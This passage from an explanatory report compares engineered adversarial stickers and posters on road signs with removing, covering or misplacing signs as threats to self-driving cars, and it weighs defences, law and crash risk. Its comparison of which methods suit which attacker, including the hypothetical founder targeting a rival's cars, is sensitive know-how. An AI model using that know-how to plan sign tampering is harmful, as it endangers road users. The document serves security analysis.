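The program classifies all 36 masked pictures. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. If not, it takes each picture with a minority label and adds a second mask in each position in turn. If a picture keeps its minority label under every second mask, the program outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

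The guarantee applies to any picture that the classifier labels correctly, without a patch, under every possible pair of masks. Now an attacker adds a patch, and mask M is one that covers it:

- The picture covered by M contains no visible part of the patch, so it gets the correct label. A wrong label can therefore never be unanimous.
- If the wrong label has the majority, the picture covered by M is in the minority. It keeps the correct label under every second mask, so the program outputs that label.
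- If a wrong label is in the minority, M is among the second masks. It covers the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label does not survive.

On ImageNet, the guarantee held for 62.1% of test pictures against one square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. Accuracy on clean pictures was 83.9%, about one percentage point lower than without the defence. The classifier has to run at least 36 times per picture in this example.

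Stop signs are difficult for this method. Zhao's patches covered 20% to 25% of the sign, which in a tightly cropped picture is about ten times the 2% limit. RP2 uses several separate stickers, while the basic guarantee covers one patch. In a whole street scene, the stickers on a distant sign take up well below 2% of the picture, but a mask large enough to cover them would also cover most of the sign, leaving the detector too little to recognise.

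Researchers have designed certified defences for detectors too. Wang and colleagues considered them especially worth testing in complete driving systems, but left this for future work. A guarantee for one frame may be more than a car needs, since it only has to detect the sign often enough to stop.

### Defences that do not depend on the cause

A map entry for a stop sign helps when the camera misses the sign, whether the cause is a sticker, low sun or a parked lorry. The protection depends on which source the software follows when the map and the camera disagree. The map is no help if the software always follows the camera, but a car that always follows the map will ignore a legitimate new sign.

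Maps also go out of date. Lambert and Hays (2022) built *Trust, but Verify*, the first dataset for training and testing programs that detect when a detailed map no longer matches the road. One example shows a street with its old lane paint stripped off. An altered sign is difficult for such a program because, if the detector misses it, it may look as if the road authority has taken the sign down.

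Temporary signs are a more basic limitation, as the school-bus incidents showed. Robohub argues that a driverless car must be able to react to things that are not on its map, such as cones, "road closed" signs and people directing traffic. But heise online's *Wrong-way driver* reports that roadworks signs confused a Waymo in Phoenix so badly that it drove in the oncoming lane and ran a red light.

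Lidar can measure the shape and position of a sign's metal plate, which a printed sticker hardly changes, but this may not be enough to tell what the sign means. Additional sensors are more useful for detecting crossing cars and pedestrians, which look the same whether or not someone has altered the sign. Wang and colleagues expected a cross-check with lidar to make attacks harder but not solve the problem, because earlier researchers had already made objects that evaded both camera and lidar.

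Tracking objects over time protects a car only from misses that come after a successful detection. A tracker that deletes an object after 40 missed frames keeps it for two seconds at 20 frames per second. At 35 mph, the car travels 31 metres in that time, more than the 20 metres it needs to stop under hard braking.

The remaining protection is for the car to drive carefully at junctions even when it detects no sign. It could slow down wherever its view of the crossing road is blocked, much as Tesla's system stops at the end of a mapped T-junction. Detecting cross traffic can't fully replace slowing down, because at 25 mph even maximum braking takes about 10 metres, plus the distance covered while the system reacts. If a hedge hides a crossing car until it is 8 metres away, the vehicle can't stop in time.

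Too much caution causes other problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark and blocked streets. Head Topics reports that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars.

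## Removing, covering or replacing the sign instead

There are easier ways to make cars drive through a junction without stopping than fooling a detector. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle, whereas the designers of engineered patterns have to simulate those conditions and still can't be sure of the result.

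Self-driving cars have to cope with missing or misleading signs even when nobody is attacking them. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors also miss some ordinary stop signs. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that designers will have to build cars that handle such errors safely, whether or not anyone prints an engineered sticker.

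### What the argument was aimed at

Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised research on defences, not the sticker attacks themselves. They cited more than fifty papers that assumed roughly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of these papers presented their defences as security measures, and the altered street sign was perhaps their most common example.

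The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that people could not see, and found none. Someone altering a street sign can scratch it, paint it or cover half of it, and the stickers used in RP2 were easy to see. A defence against faint changes does not stop someone from scratching, painting or covering a sign.

They demonstrated the problem on a defence by Madry and colleagues, then the best available for pictures of handwritten digits. The defence failed completely against an attack that changed only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the model, and half of the time it took six attempts or fewer. This attack required no access to the model's parameters.

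Such defences can also make a model worse at its ordinary job. In the tests on small pictures of objects and animals, Madry's training raised accuracy under attack by 42.3 percentage points but lowered it on clean pictures by 7.9 points. If a share q of all pictures is under attack, the training reduces the total number of errors only when

42.3 × q > 7.9 × (1 − q)

which means that q has to be above about 16%. For a different defence, Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a break-even point of 7.1%. Both figures are far above any plausible share of road signs with faint, computed changes. The comparison does treat all errors as equally costly, and an attacker could choose a junction where an error does more damage.

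The paper offers less support for the separate claim that engineered stickers don't matter. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the RP2 stickers take a lot of effort and expertise compared with a bag or a fallen sign, but only in a few sentences and a photo caption, without an experiment or an estimate of the effort involved. They also accepted that a less noticeable attack can have advantages, because the attacker may be able to deny it or use it for longer.

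Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with his colleagues' view that models that make more errors overall should be easier to attack. In a separate passage, he replied that what usually matters is whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. An attacker can compute an engineered pattern at will, rather than hoping that a car will misread an ordinary sign. This is a good reason to study such patterns, though it doesn't make them a better choice than knocking down the sign.

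### Does removal always work?

Gilmer and colleagues wrote under a photograph of a fallen stop sign that knocking it over would be "100% successful" in "tricking" the model. They had reason to put "tricking" in quotation marks, because removal always succeeds only in the sense that no detector can find an absent sign, and the model has made no mistake.

In that sense, removal transfers perfectly, because it works equally well on every manufacturer's software, including future versions. Sign memory doesn't help either, since a car that arrives after the sign is gone has nothing to store.

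A stored map or a painted stop line may still make the car stop at the junction, so a 100% success rate for an attack on the car as a whole is an assumption.

For cars with a driver, removing the sign is in one respect more dangerous than putting a sticker on it, because a driver who doesn't know the junction gets no warning either.

Gilmer and colleagues made a similar point about cheque fraud. Other researchers had suggested that a criminal could alter a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A clerk who looked at the cheque would notice the mismatch, so the criminal might do better with an ordinary forgery, which can fool both the clerk and the software.

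### Missing signs on real roads

American figures on missing signs are patchy and mostly local. The police chief in Ridgewood, New Jersey, said thieves took an average of two to three stop signs a month, according to CBS News' *Another Summer, Another Rash Of Sign Thefts In Ridgewood, New Jersey*. The Blackshear Times (2026) reports that thieves took 105 road signs of all kinds from one Georgia county in 2025, and that each cost the county about $174.

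Some junctions lose their signs repeatedly. In Texas, road workers replaced the stop sign at one rural junction at least three times in a year, according to Clarendon Live (2022). An Ohio county engineer told The Ironton Tribune about a junction where a new sign disappears or ends up on the ground within days (*Missing stop sign more than inconvenience*). MoDOT, Missouri's transport department, reported that people had deliberately removed or knocked down a series of stop signs along one highway over several days.

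These figures can't be scaled up to the whole country, because newspapers and road authorities publicise the places with the worst problems. In the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997), an engineer in Hillsborough County, Florida, estimated that vandals, thieves or collisions eventually damage or remove a quarter of all the road signs put up in the Tampa area. This is one official's estimate, and it covers far more than stop signs.

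Road authorities try to replace stop signs quickly. InTrans (2019), a transport research institute at Iowa State University, advises them to repair stop signs and other regulatory signs before warning signs. The City of Chicago's *Performance Metrics* sets a target of one day for responding to a report of a damaged or missing stop sign. Actual repair times may differ from this target, and the city can't respond until someone reports the problem.

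The number of resulting crashes is even less certain. Go! Magazine's *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014) reports an average of two deaths a year in the seven states that keep records, but it is unclear whether that is two in each state or two across all seven. The article also gives an unsourced estimate of $50 million a year for medical care and vehicle repairs after crashes caused by sign removal.

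### Two fatal crashes

Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-old men drove into a junction in Hillsborough County without stopping. A lorry with the right of way hit their car and killed all three. The stop sign on their road was lying on the ground. At least eleven trial witnesses had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash and had not reported it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

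Police charged three friends who shared a mobile home nearby. They admitted stealing about twenty other signs but denied touching this one. In 1997, a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each of them to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15.

An appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions in 2001. Davis (2001), in *Miller v. State*, explained for the majority that no direct evidence linked the three to the fallen sign. The case depended on whether they had stolen the other signs the night before the crash or several days earlier. One witness had said only that he believed it was the day before, but the prosecutor twice told the jury that he was "relatively certain". She also presented a deputy's remarks about eye movements as if they were expert evidence on lying. The court ordered a new trial, and one of the three judges thought the evidence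 had been too weak to go to a jury.

According to the National Registry of Exonerations, the witness told a court in 1997 that he had lied about the date because the prosecutor threatened him, which she denied. Several other people testified that the sign had been down for days. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001, and a court later dismissed the theft convictions after the three completed community service.

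It is unclear whether anyone removed the sign on purpose. A defence expert thought something had pushed it over, and a driver had seen a lorry reversing towards it the day before the crash. The case is good evidence that a missing stop sign can kill people, but not that vandals caused these deaths. In 2014, Go! Magazine described the convictions without mentioning that they had been overturned, which is a reason to be cautious about its other figures.

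A later case in Ohio leaves less doubt. In August 2011, a teenager covered a stop sign as a prank. An 81-year-old woman drove past it and collided with another vehicle. She and her 85-year-old sister died. Associated Press' *Ohio teen gets 4 years in stop-sign prank deaths* (2012) reports that he pleaded guilty to two counts of reckless homicide. WOUB's *Sentenced Shortened For Deadly Stop Sign Prankster* adds that a judge released him after eight months and put him on probation for three years.

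No camera or computer model played a part in either crash. By contrast, researchers made the engineered road signs that have fooled cars and detectors in published tests. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* that most such attacks were still academic proofs of concept. Three of them had helped develop RP2, so they had no obvious motive to play down the danger.

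A crime involving an engineered pattern could also go unrecognised. Police who found a stickered stop sign at a crash would probably take the stickers for graffiti, unless the car had kept its camera images and someone checked how the software had classified the sign. A lack of convictions would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had tried such an attack.

### What a pattern offers that removal does not

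People may tolerate an engineered pattern for much longer than a missing sign. A sticker that looks like graffiti could stay up for weeks and affect every vulnerable car that passes. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, the paper on the DiffSign posters, argues that routine sign inspections are less likely to reveal an attack that uses a false sign, because the attacker doesn't touch a real one.

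This is plausible, but the tests described so far did not measure how long such a sticker or poster stays up on a street. The difference may also be smaller than it seems. The Florida sign lay on the ground for about a day, and possibly several, while people drove past and did nothing. InTrans counts painting or marring a sign as vandalism and wants it repaired quickly, so a sign with a graffiti-like sticker would also be due for repair. Extra time is also of little use if the pattern doesn't fool passing cars, as in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern that Wang and colleagues tested on the parking roof.

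A pattern can also affect machines without affecting people. Calo and colleagues describe a hypothetical company founder who learns how to alter stop signs so that his own driverless cars misread them. He takes his cars off the road, then alters the signs near a competitor's plant. Removing those signs would endanger every driver in the area and bring out a repair crew, whereas altering them might harm only the competitor's cars.

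For an attacker like this, removing the sign is a poor substitute. But the founder's plan works only if a pattern that fools his own detector also fools his competitor's. Testing patterns on the competitor's car beforehand would help, but that is harder with a robotaxi that only its operator controls than with a car anyone can buy.

Some simple methods interfere only with machines. In the summer of 2023, activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis to protest against the companies' expansion. Each car stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. Because the cones stopped the cars instead of making them miss a sign, this method suits an attacker who wants disruption, not a collision. The cones were also easy to notice, which suited the protesters.

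Deniability is a weaker advantage of printed patterns. Someone caught with a strange-looking sticker could claim it was art, and DiffSign argues that a poster resembling an advertisement or street art doesn't violate traffic rules. But a pattern computed against a known detector is also evidence. Investigators can run the detector on it and may find the program that made it on the attacker's computer. A fallen sign is much weaker evidence, because wind and lorries also knock signs over. In the Florida case, the manslaughter convictions didn't stand even though the suspects had admitted stealing other signs in the same area.

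Gilmer's point about expertise weakens once someone publishes a working pattern. Computing the pattern may take a specialist, but anyone with a colour printer can copy the file, as Brown and colleagues noted about their "toaster" patch. The pattern only has to be designed once, and using it at each junction is no harder than sticking up a poster.

A published file may work on only a few models, a software update may make it useless, and the manufacturer can train its detector on the same pattern. Simple interference spreads just as easily. People can learn from a news report that a cone stops a robotaxi, and they were stealing stop signs long before cars had machine vision. With either method, someone still has to visit each junction.

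Removing a sign doesn't let an attacker choose what a car reads. For example, it can't make the car read "85 mph" or stop on a fast road. Engineered patterns do this well, as the DiffSign posters showed.

Simple methods can also produce false readings, as the tape on the 35 mph sign did. Putting a genuine sign in the wrong place may be the most reliable method. The cars on the parking roof displayed the unaltered control signs in all 15 drives, although no road authority had put them there. But the signs stood at the correct height and distance from the lane, so the test doesn't show whether the cars would have displayed them in more unusual positions.

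An engineered poster is most useful to someone who wants cars to misread a sign in a particular way without alerting other drivers, and only where the pattern is known to fool the cars' software. Someone who just wants to cause a crash at a junction does not need one.

### How the law treats each method

Removing or covering a sign is a crime under ordinary law, whatever its effect on a computer. The Ohio teenager was originally charged with involuntary manslaughter and tampering with a street sign as well as reckless homicide, according to the Associated Press' *Ohio teen pleads guilty in stop sign prank deaths*. Clarendon Live notes that people who steal signs can also be liable if the theft causes a collision that hurts someone.

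Such laws generally also cover stickers. California's Vehicle Code forbids defacing, knocking down or removing an official sign, or attaching anything to it, without authority. RP2's stickers would clearly break that rule on a public road. Another section prohibits unofficial signs that imitate or resemble official ones. It would apply to a genuine-looking stop sign on the wrong road, and possibly to a DiffSign poster. A court would have to decide whether a poster "resembles" a stop sign if computers recognize it as one but people don't.

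It is harder to say whether altering a sign to mislead a car also counts as hacking. Calo and colleagues examined the question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against breaking into computers. The law makes it a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization. Courts interpret "protected computer" very broadly and have applied the term to mobile phones. Penalties can reach 20 years in prison for repeat offences or those that threaten death or injury.

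The argument for applying the law is that an altered sign sends false information to the car and so endangers the public. Courts have accepted unusual kinds of transmission before. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court counted a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch centre as a transmission. In other cases, courts found that flooding a company or website with messages caused damage because the owners could no longer use their systems properly. Calo and colleagues observed that courts tend to read the law more broadly when public safety is at stake.

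The case against is about equally strong. Someone who alters a sign does not bypass a password or any other protection, and the car's detector processes camera images as its designers intended. It may also be a stretch to call a mark on a metal sign a transmission of information to a computer. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler won money by pressing a poker machine's buttons in an order that exposed a software error. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but declined to treat the trick as hacking because he had not bypassed any security. Other courts don't have to follow that unpublished decision.

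Calo and colleagues concluded that the law was unclear, and they saw a risk in interpreting it too broadly. If altering a sign to mislead a car is hacking, then wearing make-up to confuse a face recognition camera at an airport might be too. The law also punishes attempts, so a court might have to decide whether one sticker is an attempted attack on every passing car, including those driven by people.

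By the same reasoning, the law could treat the less dangerous act more severely. A person who knocks down a sign sends no false information to a car, and so seems even less likely to count as a hacker than a person who puts a sticker on one. But the fallen sign endangers everyone at the junction, while the sticker may affect only a few cars. State laws on road signs and homicide avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the car's software works.

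Researchers also risk prosecution or lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act has no exception for security research, unlike the federal law against bypassing copy protection, which exempts some encryption research. Calo and colleagues feared that a broad reading of the act would discourage outsiders from testing cars and other AI systems, and they asked for an explicit exemption. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research, but this policy is not a law and does not prevent a company from suing.

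In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's rule against exceeding authorized access to a computer. The argument about stop signs relies instead on the act's provision on damage, so the decision does not settle it.

The act also places no liability on companies whose products are easy to attack. Calo and colleagues suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which already brings cases against firms with poor data security, could treat it as unfair to sell a system that is too easy to trick. They recognised a possible tension between asking for a narrow definition of hacking in criminal cases and asking for broader duties for manufacturers. They replied that the commission could require resistance to known tricks without classifying those tricks as hacking.

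### The four methods compared

The table compares the four methods for a stop sign or speed limit sign. "Mapped cars" are cars that can check what their cameras see against a stored map of signs.

| | Engineered pattern | Plain alteration | Removal or full covering | Misplaced genuine sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | High to design, low to copy | Low | Very low | Low |
| Measured reliability | Hid signs in 2 of 30 combinations on production cars; false signs appeared in 97% of tests on two cars | Tape misled two 2016 Teslas; no general rate | Not measured on cars, but no detector can find an absent sign | Cars displayed the sign in 15 of 15 drives on the parking roof |
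| Effect on people | Small if they can still read the real sign | Ranges from none to a misread sign | Severe for drivers who don't know the junction | Drivers may obey it |
| Effect on mapped cars | Map may reveal a hidden or false sign | Map may reveal the wrong reading | Car may still stop if its software trusts the map | Map may reveal the conflict |
| Time to discovery | Unknown, possibly long | Unknown | At least a day in the Florida case | Unknown, probably short on a busy road |
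| Defence that helps | Better detectors, maps, sign inspections | Better detectors, maps, sign inspections | Fast repair, maps, caution at junctions | Maps, checks on whether a sign makes sense in its location |

The reliability figures come from different kinds of test and can't be ranked directly.

### How a road authority might estimate the danger

A road authority can compare a knocked-down sign with a stickered one by estimating how many vehicles fail to stop before someone repairs the sign:

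missed stops = vehicles per day × share affected × days in place

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 vehicles a day approach a junction on the road with the stop sign. Someone knocks the sign down, 20% of drivers don't realise they have to stop, and a crew replaces the sign after one day. That makes 1,000 × 0.20 × 1 = 200 missed stops.

Suppose instead that someone applies an engineered sticker, and it stays up for 60 days. Only 2% of the vehicles rely on cameras to stop and have no driver who would correct a mistake, and the pattern hides the sign from 5% of those. The share affected is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one vehicle in a thousand. The table shows this case and three others.

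| Case | Share affected | Days in place | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign down, fast repair | 20% | 1 | 200 |
| Sign down, slow repair | 20% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Sticker, few vulnerable cars | 0.1% | 60 | 60 |
| Sticker, many vulnerable cars | 15% | 60 | 9,000 |

In the last case, 30% of the vehicles rely on their cameras and the pattern works on half of them. The sticker then causes 45 times as many missed stops as a fallen sign that a crew replaces within a day.

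The two methods cause the same number of missed stops well before that point. A sticker that stays up for 60 days causes 200 missed stops if it affects one vehicle in 300. A pattern that works on 5% of camera-dependent vehicles would reach that rate once those vehicles made up about 7% of the traffic. The argument that removal is more dangerous could therefore weaken as more cars drive themselves, even if the patterns don't improve. It would become stronger if those cars also used maps that showed where to stop.

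Most vehicles that run a stop sign meet nobody, so a missed stop usually does not cause a crash. Many drivers passed the fallen sign in Florida before the fatal collision. To estimate crashes, the authority would also need to know the chance that another vehicle is crossing at that moment, which is higher at a busy junction.

The average can also hide a concentrated risk. A pattern that works on 5% of camera-dependent vehicles may work every time on one model and never on the others. If a robotaxi company uses only that model, its entire fleet could miss the sign.

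A road authority has little influence over which detectors manufacturers use, but it can reduce how long a damaged or altered sign stays in place. If inspectors found and removed the sticker within a week instead of 60 days, the 9,000 missed stops in the worst case would fall to 1,050. The inspections would also find fallen signs that drivers had noticed but not reported.
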